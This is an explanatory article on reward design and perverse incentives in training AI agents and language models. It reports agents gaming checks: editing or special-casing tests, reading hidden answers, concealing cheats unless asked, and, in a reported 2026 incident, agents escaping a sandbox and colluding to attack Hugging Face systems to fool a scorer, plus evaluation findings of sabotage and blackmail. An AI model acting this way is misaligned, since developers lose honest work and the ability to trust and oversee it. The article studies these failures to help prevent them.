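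*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that a high penalty can still bring the reward for a long correct answer close to zero. At a penalty of 0.000125 per token, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens would earn nothing, the same as a wrong one. A moderate penalty isn't always safe either. Lee and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers in two runs that were identical except for their random starting conditions. One model finished at 84.4% on MATH-500 and the other at 59.6%.

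They therefore adjusted the reward during training. Their method compares the length of each correct answer with a budget based on the recent average length of correct answers. It raises the weight of the brevity bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by 2 percentage points or more. The model reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens than before training. Training for correctness alone had already cut tokens by 26%, so the bonus doesn't account for the whole reduction. On the hardest problems in the set, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

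*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes similar safeguards, including one method that turns off the penalty whenever accuracy falls.

Another approach is to allow more tokens for harder problems. If the hard problem above had a budget of 8,000 tokens and only the excess were penalised, the full attempt would return 0.30 and the guess 0.05. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the penalty mainly to simple questions and removes it from wrong answers. But it also gives −1 to any answer that exceeds the maximum length, which is less than an ordinary wrong answer receives. A model that is running out of space is therefore still better off guessing than continuing to reason.

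A length budget should be a maximum rather than an exact target. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that infers what a user wants and writes a search query, notes that a model rewarded for hitting an exact length can fill the space with repetition. A short answer may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model produced a popular query without using the input. With a fixed length penalty, continued training eventually removed the model's reasoning faster than it could learn to write well-founded queries without it. The report concludes that brevity should be rewarded only if the query is still good.

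### Penalties for what an agent does

An agent can avoid a penalty on actions simply by doing nothing. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They want to train agents to call companies on a customer's behalf without calling outside business hours or skipping security checks. Rewarding only the outcome doesn't discourage these shortcuts, which may even help the agent succeed.

One experiment isolated this perverse incentive by training a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. One version lost points for each invalid proof step and received no points for progress or a finished proof. The highest possible score was therefore 0, which the model could get by not attempting a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Three versions with rewards and no penalty kept proving theorems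 in every run.

Li and Shi give four principles for designing penalties, one of which is to keep the reward for the outcome as the agent's main reason to act. The proof experiment shows what happens when this principle is not followed. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a file before changing it, models trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding penalties and the other measures below kept the success rate high, and the models almost stopped breaking the rules.

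Li and Shi also advise penalising specific actions that a program can check, rather than a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none. They tested such a penalty on TerminalBench, where a model types commands into a real computer system. A penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model's productive commands rose from about 4 to 13, so it wasn't just doing less. But it solved only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so the result may not hold for a more capable model. The experiment also didn't compare the two kinds of penalty directly. In a separate file-handling task, a penalty for every step made learning worse, which supports the advice.

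Each penalty should also have a matching reward for the permitted action, such as a point for reading the file first. Learning was slower and less stable without these rewards. But when Li and Shi added a reward for progress to the penalty in the proof experiment, two of the three runs still collapsed, while the third reached 100%.

The last rule is that the agent must sometimes perform the permitted action during training and must not be able to fake it. In one test, a model had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. No version trained on rewards alone succeeded, because the model never read the access file and so never earned the reward for reading it. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded every time on new examples.

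To show the danger of an unreliable judge, Li and Shi replaced a fixed rule with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken the rule. About 6% of the violations it reported were false, and the model completed no tasks in any run. With the fixed rule, the average success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one successful run out of three would give, although Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run.

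In a simulated airline help desk, a model had to follow reasonable general procedures, such as confirming before making a change, and soon learned not to make changes at all. Rules taken from the airline's own policies avoided this, but on average the model did no better with them than with a reward for the outcome alone.

Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. The proof experiment is strong evidence that a penalty alone fails, because the same result follows from the arithmetic. The finer comparisons need independent replication.

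### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Sometimes an agent should stop trying. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained customer-service agents to cope with failing tools. In some episodes the agent could succeed by retrying, in others it had to switch to a different tool, and in the rest every route was blocked and it should have stopped and referred the customer to someone else.

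A completed task earned up to 1 point, with 0.02 deducted for each step after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. A 20-step success therefore earned 0.84. An unfinished task earned at most 0.3, in proportion to the required actions completed. Repeating the same call reduced the reward in both cases. The deduction for extra steps applied only to successes, like a length penalty applied only to correct answers, so a failing agent gained nothing by quitting early.

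The reward had no positive term for stopping when the task was impossible. If every route was blocked after the agent had completed two of four required actions, it earned 0.15 whether it stopped or kept trying different calls. Chen and colleagues left the term out because they feared it would encourage agents to stop too soon. They relied instead on written instructions about when to give up and on practice with impossible tasks.

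Their concern is reasonable, even though they can tell from their simulator which tasks are impossible and could reward stopping only on those. The agent doesn't have that information, so it has to choose based on probabilities. Suppose that after several failures there is a 60% chance that the task is impossible, and a 25% chance that carrying on would succeed and earn 1 point. Carrying on is then worth 0.25 points on average. If stopping on an impossible task earns 0.5, stopping is worth 0.30 on average, so the agent should stop. If it earns 0.3, stopping is worth 0.18, so the agent should carry on. The right reward depends on how much the designers mind an abandoned customer compared with a wasted search.

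After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 26.4% of its tasks when tools failed, up from 20.1%, even without the written instructions. Its success rate when tools worked did not change. The tests scored only tasks that the model could complete, so they don't show whether it had learned to stop at the right time.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A question-answering model faces the same choice when it is uncertain about a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such confident, plausible falsehoods are called *hallucinations*.

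Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages them to guess. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess's average score equals its chance of being right. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance, scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this a perverse incentive.

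Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering scores on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p > k ÷ (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k ÷ (1 + k) = t, which gives

k = t ÷ (1 − t)

This is the indifference point from the driving audit, with "I don't know" in place of the parked car.

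| Confidence required, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile when confidence is above two-thirds.

The argument explains only why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues show separately that a model can pick up errors when it first learns from text, before anyone grades its answers. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Changing the tests might not be enough. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, people who rate models' answers often prefer confident ones, and training on those ratings would still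 reward bluffing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are crude. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose lose the same number of points, and a biography with one false date is marked wrong just like one that is mostly invented. Ideally the penalty would match the harm, but the harm varies with the user and the purpose. Their argument is also mathematical, and includes no experiment showing that a change in grading alters a model's behaviour.

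### Training models on the stated penalty

Researchers later tried training with such penalties, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first attempts. Some used one fixed penalty, which builds a single level of caution into the model. Wu and colleagues put a different confidence target t in each question and penalised wrong answers by t ÷ (1 − t), but the model hallucinated about as often whatever the target. Other researchers argued that a single model lacks the capacity to learn every level of caution.

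He and colleagues trace the failure to dividing by the standard deviation, which also amplifies small length penalties. Suppose half the attempts in a group are right and half are wrong. With t = 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. With t = 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The size of the penalty therefore affects training only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an "I don't know", and those were rare.

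They solve this by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. But a penalty of 9 then affects training far more than a penalty of 1, which makes training unstable. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t fixes the instability. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so answering is still worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. The model failed to learn the difference between targets when they used this scaling from the start, so they began with the full penalties and phased the scaling in.

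With these changes, one 4-billion-parameter model learned several levels of caution in He and colleagues' experiment, though not perfectly. As the target t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the proportion of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On AIME problems, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones.

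The method helped much less with obscure facts, where hallucination is a particular problem. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, the model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained without a reward for caution. It guessed less often than that model and lost about half as many points under a scoring rule based on the same penalties, but it would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

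## Language-model agents that cheat on the test instead of doing the task

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or admit that it doesn't know. An agent that runs commands and edits files can also fool the check. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a function, then scores the function with tests that run it on several inputs and compare the outputs with expected values. If the agent can't write the function, it can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected values. This is *reward hacking*, or obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend and would not accept.

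The developer prefers working code to an honest report of failure, and prefers that report to fake code that passes the tests. But working code and fake code each score 1 point, while an honest report of failure scores 0. The worst outcome therefore scores the same as the best, and an agent that is unsure it can succeed honestly scores higher on average by faking.

### When cheating pays

Suppose honest work succeeds with probability p and earns 1 point, while an honest failure earns 0. Cheating always passes the tests, but a reviewer catches it with probability q, and the agent then loses F points instead of earning 1. The average return from cheating is (1 − q) − qF, so cheating pays better than honest work when

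q < (1 − p) ÷ (1 + F)

The table gives the detection rate below which cheating pays.

| Chance of honest success | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

With no penalty, an agent caught cheating scores 0, the same as one that fails honestly. On an impossible task, cheating therefore has a higher expected score than honest work unless the reviewer catches every case. The first row also matters for easier tasks, because an agent can try honestly and cheat only after it has failed. By then its chance of honest success is close to zero, however easy the task looked at first.

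Raising the penalty can deter cheating, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful. If the reviewer wrongly flags 3% of honest solutions and the penalty is 9 points, an honest solution earns only 0.70 points on average. Another fix is to give h points for an honest report of failure. An agent that has failed then gains by cheating only if q, the chance of being caught, is below (1 − h) ÷ (1 + F), where F is the penalty. With h = 0.5 and no penalty, the reviewer has to catch half the cheats instead of all of them. But as with a reward for stopping on impossible tasks, the agent may give up too soon.

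### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating with programming tasks that agents could not pass honestly. They took the tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, where an agent has to repair large real programs. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written description. In *one-off* tasks it changed one expected value, for example from 2 to 3. In *conflicting* tasks it added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers told agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so every pass counted as cheating.

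GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict instructions and a way to end the run | 9% | 12% | Much smaller effect |

The strict instructions already told agents to stop, but an agent that stopped still had to complete a fixed number of turns, with a report of the failed tests after each submission. The new option let an agent end the run at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. It offered no reward, so it didn't change the reward for cheating. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5 and o3 had treated the repeated failure reports as a demand to keep trying.

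Wording mattered even more on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, where stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Both models still cheated on more than 85% of tasks when Zhong and colleagues removed from the loosest instructions the request for code that would "pass all tests", a phrase an agent might reasonably take as permission to cheat.

The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected the test inputs. A few created objects that compared equal to anything, or wrote functions that counted how many times a test had called them and changed the answer accordingly. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss. This restriction prevented test editing, which was the Claude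 models' main method, but not the other three methods.

Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard tasks. The condition above doesn't predict this because it leaves out the effort of cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent working on a large program has to understand a good deal of the code even to cheat.

### One added sentence

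In the single-author preprint *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave altered LiveCodeBench tasks to three newer Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. All the cheating occurred on one-off tasks, and each time the model added a special case to satisfy the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the one-off tasks.

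| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Sonnet solved the ordinary tasks as often as before. The three notices about review and recording might have made detection seem more likely, although none of them mentioned a penalty. The most effective sentence didn't mention detection, so Sonnet was probably not just weighing the risk of being caught and may often have been unsure what the developer wanted.

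These models did not usually cheat as a last resort. In 16 of 55 cases they wrote the special case before running any test, and they were no more likely to cheat after a longer series of failed tests. The models disclosed the special case all 55 times when Ghosh asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus did not mention it unprompted in any of 52 cases.

An AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while a set of fixed rules caught 27, or 49%. At the 49% rate, cheating on an impossible task still earns 0.51 points on average if there is no penalty, and a penalty must exceed 1.04 points to bring that average below zero. The AI judges in ImpossibleBench caught 86–89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. At 42%, the penalty must exceed about 1.4 points. Detection rates may also fall once a developer trains a model on the results, because penalising visible signs of cheating can teach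 the model to hide it.

### Tasks that look possible

An agent given a contradictory test may decide that the task is broken and openly repair it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses assignments that look possible. In one, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken using only visual clues, but a nearby file shows where the answer is stored. Learning where the answer is stored doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read or use it does.

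The table gives cheating rates for nine current agents. The overall figure averages ten categories. Nine of these are cheating rates, and the other measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion.

| Agent | Overall | Office work | Board games | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 100% | 2% | 10% |
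| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 94% | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 55% | 100% | 15% |

Whether an agent cheats in one category of task is a poor guide to whether it cheats in others. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never cheated on software repair tasks but always cheated on office tasks.

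Some agents clearly understood what they were not allowed to do, although most of the assignments only imply it. In a test of protein design, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next command. Still, a one-sentence change to the prompt sharply reduced cheating in the chess task. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

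These percentages describe a model in a particular set-up, because they also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools. Muse Spark's average rate, excluding the forecasting category, rose from 42% to 97% when Phan and colleagues replaced its maker's software with a general-purpose alternative.

### When cheating in training spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved more widely, although a reward for passing coding tests gave them no direct reason to do so. Jose and Stastny, who repeated part of the work, write in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that MacDiarmid's models cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and tried to undermine oversight.

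MacDiarmid and colleagues also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The instruction didn't change the reward, so it can't have worked by making a different behaviour earn more reward. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to the model already associating cheating with bad conduct in general. On this view, the instruction works by presenting cheating as something other than bad conduct.

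Jose and Stastny tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, based on ImpossibleBench. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, such as whether a model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. The average rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned. Models trained with the instruction cheated but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that never learned to cheat.

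Teaching the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable did not reduce its misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37–0.55, compared with 0.25–0.36 for cheating models given neither the documents nor the instruction.

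The evidence for the instruction is mixed. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. In a separate study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, it was hard to predict which instructions would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Both the original study and Jose and Stastny's replication gave models hints about how to cheat, so neither shows how often a model would discover cheating on its own and then misbehave more widely. The replication also used staged scenarios and relied on another AI model to score the behaviour. Even where the instruction works, the model learns to cheat, so the developer still has to repair the tests to get honest work.

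### How to score a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

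| Treatment of cheated attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model solves 4 of 10 long tasks honestly, fails 2 and cheats on 4. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 67% if they are left out and 80% if they count as successes. The 40% figure is right if the model could not have solved any of the cheated tasks honestly, the 80% figure is right if it could have solved them all, and the 67% figure is right if it would have solved them at the same rate as the others.

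METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the requirement did not change its conclusions.

Developers have to make the same choice when they reward a model in training. If they count a detected cheat as a failure, it scores 0 points, as in the "no penalty" column above. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but in training it means that an agent that can't do the task loses nothing by cheating.

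### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent had to obtain a secret string called a flag, and its instructions required it to use one specified flaw.

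Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

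In an early account, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's early report also says that they tried to find solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

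The agents had already found a way to produce flags without completing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution. This explanation fits the agents' messages and written reasoning better than the idea that they were looking for answers, though some may have wanted both answers and a way to fool the scorer.

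The incentive resembles the first row of the cheating table. An agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly, so any chance of fooling the scorer was better than giving up. Expecting a check did not deter these agents, who worked together to defeat it. Some thought they were already certain to be disqualified, so they had even less to lose, like the robber whose sentence would hardly rise if he committed a worse crime. One agent used this argument to recruit another for a risky experiment.

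Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, so the pursuit of a higher score doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was unethical and outside the task. The agents believed it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings, which may have contributed.

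Experiments also show that cheating can spread between agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), small models that had learned to cheat in training led stronger models to cheat too, through shared code, memory and written plans.

OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model involved. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also reports that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests the set-up mattered a great deal, although the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself.

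The investigators' account of the motive is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had faked, mostly as small tests. The investigators couldn't question the other model, an internal prototype responsible for most of the activity. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's explanation.

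## How to detect a perverse incentive

A designer can find many perverse incentives before training by calculating a few returns. This is much easier than inferring agents' motives from transcripts, as investigators had to do after the Hugging Face incident. Later checks take more work, but they can catch behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### Scoring hand-written runs before training

Suppose a company is designing a reward function for a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements. A normal trip takes 20 minutes and passes ten checkpoints, two minutes apart, the last at the customer's door. The robot earns 50 points for a delivery and 5 points each time it moves forward to the next checkpoint, and it loses 1 point per minute. If it hits a pedestrian, it loses 10 points and the run ends. The robot can also end the run by handing the job back to a dispatcher, for 0 points. The time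 limit is 60 minutes, and there is no discounting.

The designers write down six runs, rank them, and only then calculate the returns.

| Run, from best to worst for the designers | Original rule | Collision penalty of 100 | Same penalty, checkpoint rewards cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers after 20 minutes | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Hands the job back at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits in the depot until the time limit | −60 | −60 | −60 |
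| Parks at the ninth checkpoint until the time limit | −15 | −15 | −60 |
| Goes back and forth between the depot and the first checkpoint until the time limit | 15 | 15 | −60 |
| Hits a pedestrian after nine checkpoints | 17 | −73 | −118 |

Under the original rule, the collision has the second-highest return. The robot collects 45 points on the way, which is more than it loses from the 18 minutes and the penalty combined. Going back and forth comes third, because each four-minute round trip earns 5 points and loses 4.

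Raising the collision penalty to 100 puts the collision last, but a robot that can't complete the trip still does best by going back and forth. In the last column, the checkpoint rewards are also potential-based, so the robot loses 5 points whenever it moves back a checkpoint, and it loses any checkpoint points it still has when the run ends, for whatever reason. The returns then match the designers' ranking, except that three ways of wasting an hour tie. A small penalty for time on the pavement would separate waiting in the depot from the other two.

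A repair can change which version of a bad run scores highest, so the designers should look for the highest-scoring version again after each repair. Under the last rule, the highest-scoring collision happens in the first minute and returns −101, which is still below every harmless run.

A reward rule can rank the outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. Under the last rule, the indifference point between setting out and handing the job back is a 118 ÷ 148, or about 0.80, chance of a safe trip, so setting out earns the robot more on average even if it hits someone on one trip in five. If the designers would accept one collision in 100,000 trips, the penalty has to be about 3 million points. As with the driving programs, they might have to raise it in stages to keep a robot from refusing every job early in training.

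This check takes little arithmetic, but it covers only the runs on the list. Under the original rule, a robot that goes back and forth for 40 minutes and then delivers the parcel gets a return of 90, more than any run in the table. The designers would probably miss this run if they thought of looping and delivering as separate behaviours.

### How experts write reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 experts do the same, though they defined "expert" broadly enough to include 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates.

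The task took place in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

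Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward function, so a weak learning algorithm could not affect the result. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions led to the intended behaviour. Only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners, so the rest failed to express the task.

One participant gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
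|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty again. The rewards seem sensible as ratings of how good each situation is, and most participants (83%) ranked situations in this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Participants would have seen the problem if they had scored whole runs.

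Trial and error also makes it hard to separate the effect of the reward function from that of the algorithm. With one reward function, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes using one algorithm, but only 107 using another. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The study used a single game, but it shows that the result of a training run, whether good or disappointing, isn't enough to tell whether the reward function is right.

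### Measuring how well a reward function agrees with people

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a number, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person compares pairs of runs, and the designer checks whether the returns agree. If P pairs agree and Q pairs are reversed, the coefficient is

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

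X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts the pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The six delivery runs make 15 pairs. The original rule ranks 7 pairs as the designers do and 8 in the opposite order, so the coefficient is −0.07. The larger collision penalty raises it to 0.47, and the last rule, with 12 agreements and 3 ties, raises it to 0.89.

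In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient led them to select, 41% more often, reward functions that trained good policies, and 82% preferred having it. The coefficient requires people to rank runs, but not a "true" reward function for comparison. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning reward functions to learning them.

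A coefficient can be high despite a dangerous reversal, because every pair counts equally. In Knox's example, a car that crashes on one trip in ten scores higher than a parked one. Suppose people rank those two the other way round but rank a successful trip and a crash as the returns do. Five of the six pairs then agree, which gives a coefficient of 0.67, even though the reversed pair determines whether the car should drive at all.

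Two other measures compare one reward function directly with another. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2021, puts both functions into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, then measures how closely the rewards correlate over a sample of steps. STARC, a later family of measures from Joar Skalse and colleagues, also standardises the rewards, but its result puts upper and lower limits on how much worse a policy trained on the wrong function could be. Both are useful for testing methods that learn rewards, where researchers know the true function, but Muslimani and colleagues point out that designers usually don't have one.

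These measures can also miss termination and survival bias. They treat a constant added to every reward as potential-based shaping and discard it, but in a task that can end early, that constant can reverse the ranking of outcomes, as with the robot and the glass. The comparison therefore has to include the final state as one that repeats for ever with a reward of zero.

### Causal influence diagrams

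A *causal influence diagram* helps designers work out which parts of the world an agent could gain by influencing. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can get more reward by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to study agents that interfere with their own rewards.

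Suppose the delivery company bases the robot's reward on the customer's rating. The diagram then has two paths:

robot's actions → parcel's condition → rating → reward

robot's actions → customer's mood → rating → reward

Because of the second path, the robot might gain by flattering or pestering customers. If the company replaces the rating with a sensor in the parcel, no path leads from the customer's mood to the reward, so the robot gains nothing by changing that mood. But if the robot can reach the sensor, a new path runs through the sensor's reading, and the designers need to consider tampering.

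Everitt and colleagues explain that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Leaving out a real arrow can therefore lead a reader to conclude wrongly that an incentive is absent. The diagram also doesn't include quantities, so it would be the same for all three versions of the delivery rule, even though only the first scores a collision higher than handing the job back.

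### Tests with a known answer

Once training begins, a bias can also come from the learning program. Freire and colleagues built two tiny tasks that detect the two biases of imitation learners. In both, the agent can move between two states until the time limit or go to a third state, which ends the episode. The agent earns 1 point per step in EarlyTerm+ and loses 1 point per step in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to stay as long as possible in the first task and end the episode at once in the second.

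The two versions of GAIL that prolong episodes matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. Testing on either task alone would have made a biased program look competent.

Another task, RiskyPath, has a safe route to a goal worth 1 point and a shortcut that is equally likely to reach the goal or a state worth −100 points. The shortcut averages −49.5 points, but a method that assumes the agent can control which outcome occurs may still select it.

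These tests run quickly and isolate one fault at a time. They don't check the reward function a designer wrote for a real task, so a sound learning program that passes all of them would still learn to exploit the original delivery rule.

### Watching return, length and success separately

For the real task, designers need to record more than the return. Suppose the delivery robot goes through three stages under the original rule.

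| Behaviour | Average return | Average length | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers 30% of the time, otherwise hands the job back at once | 24 | 6 minutes | 30% |
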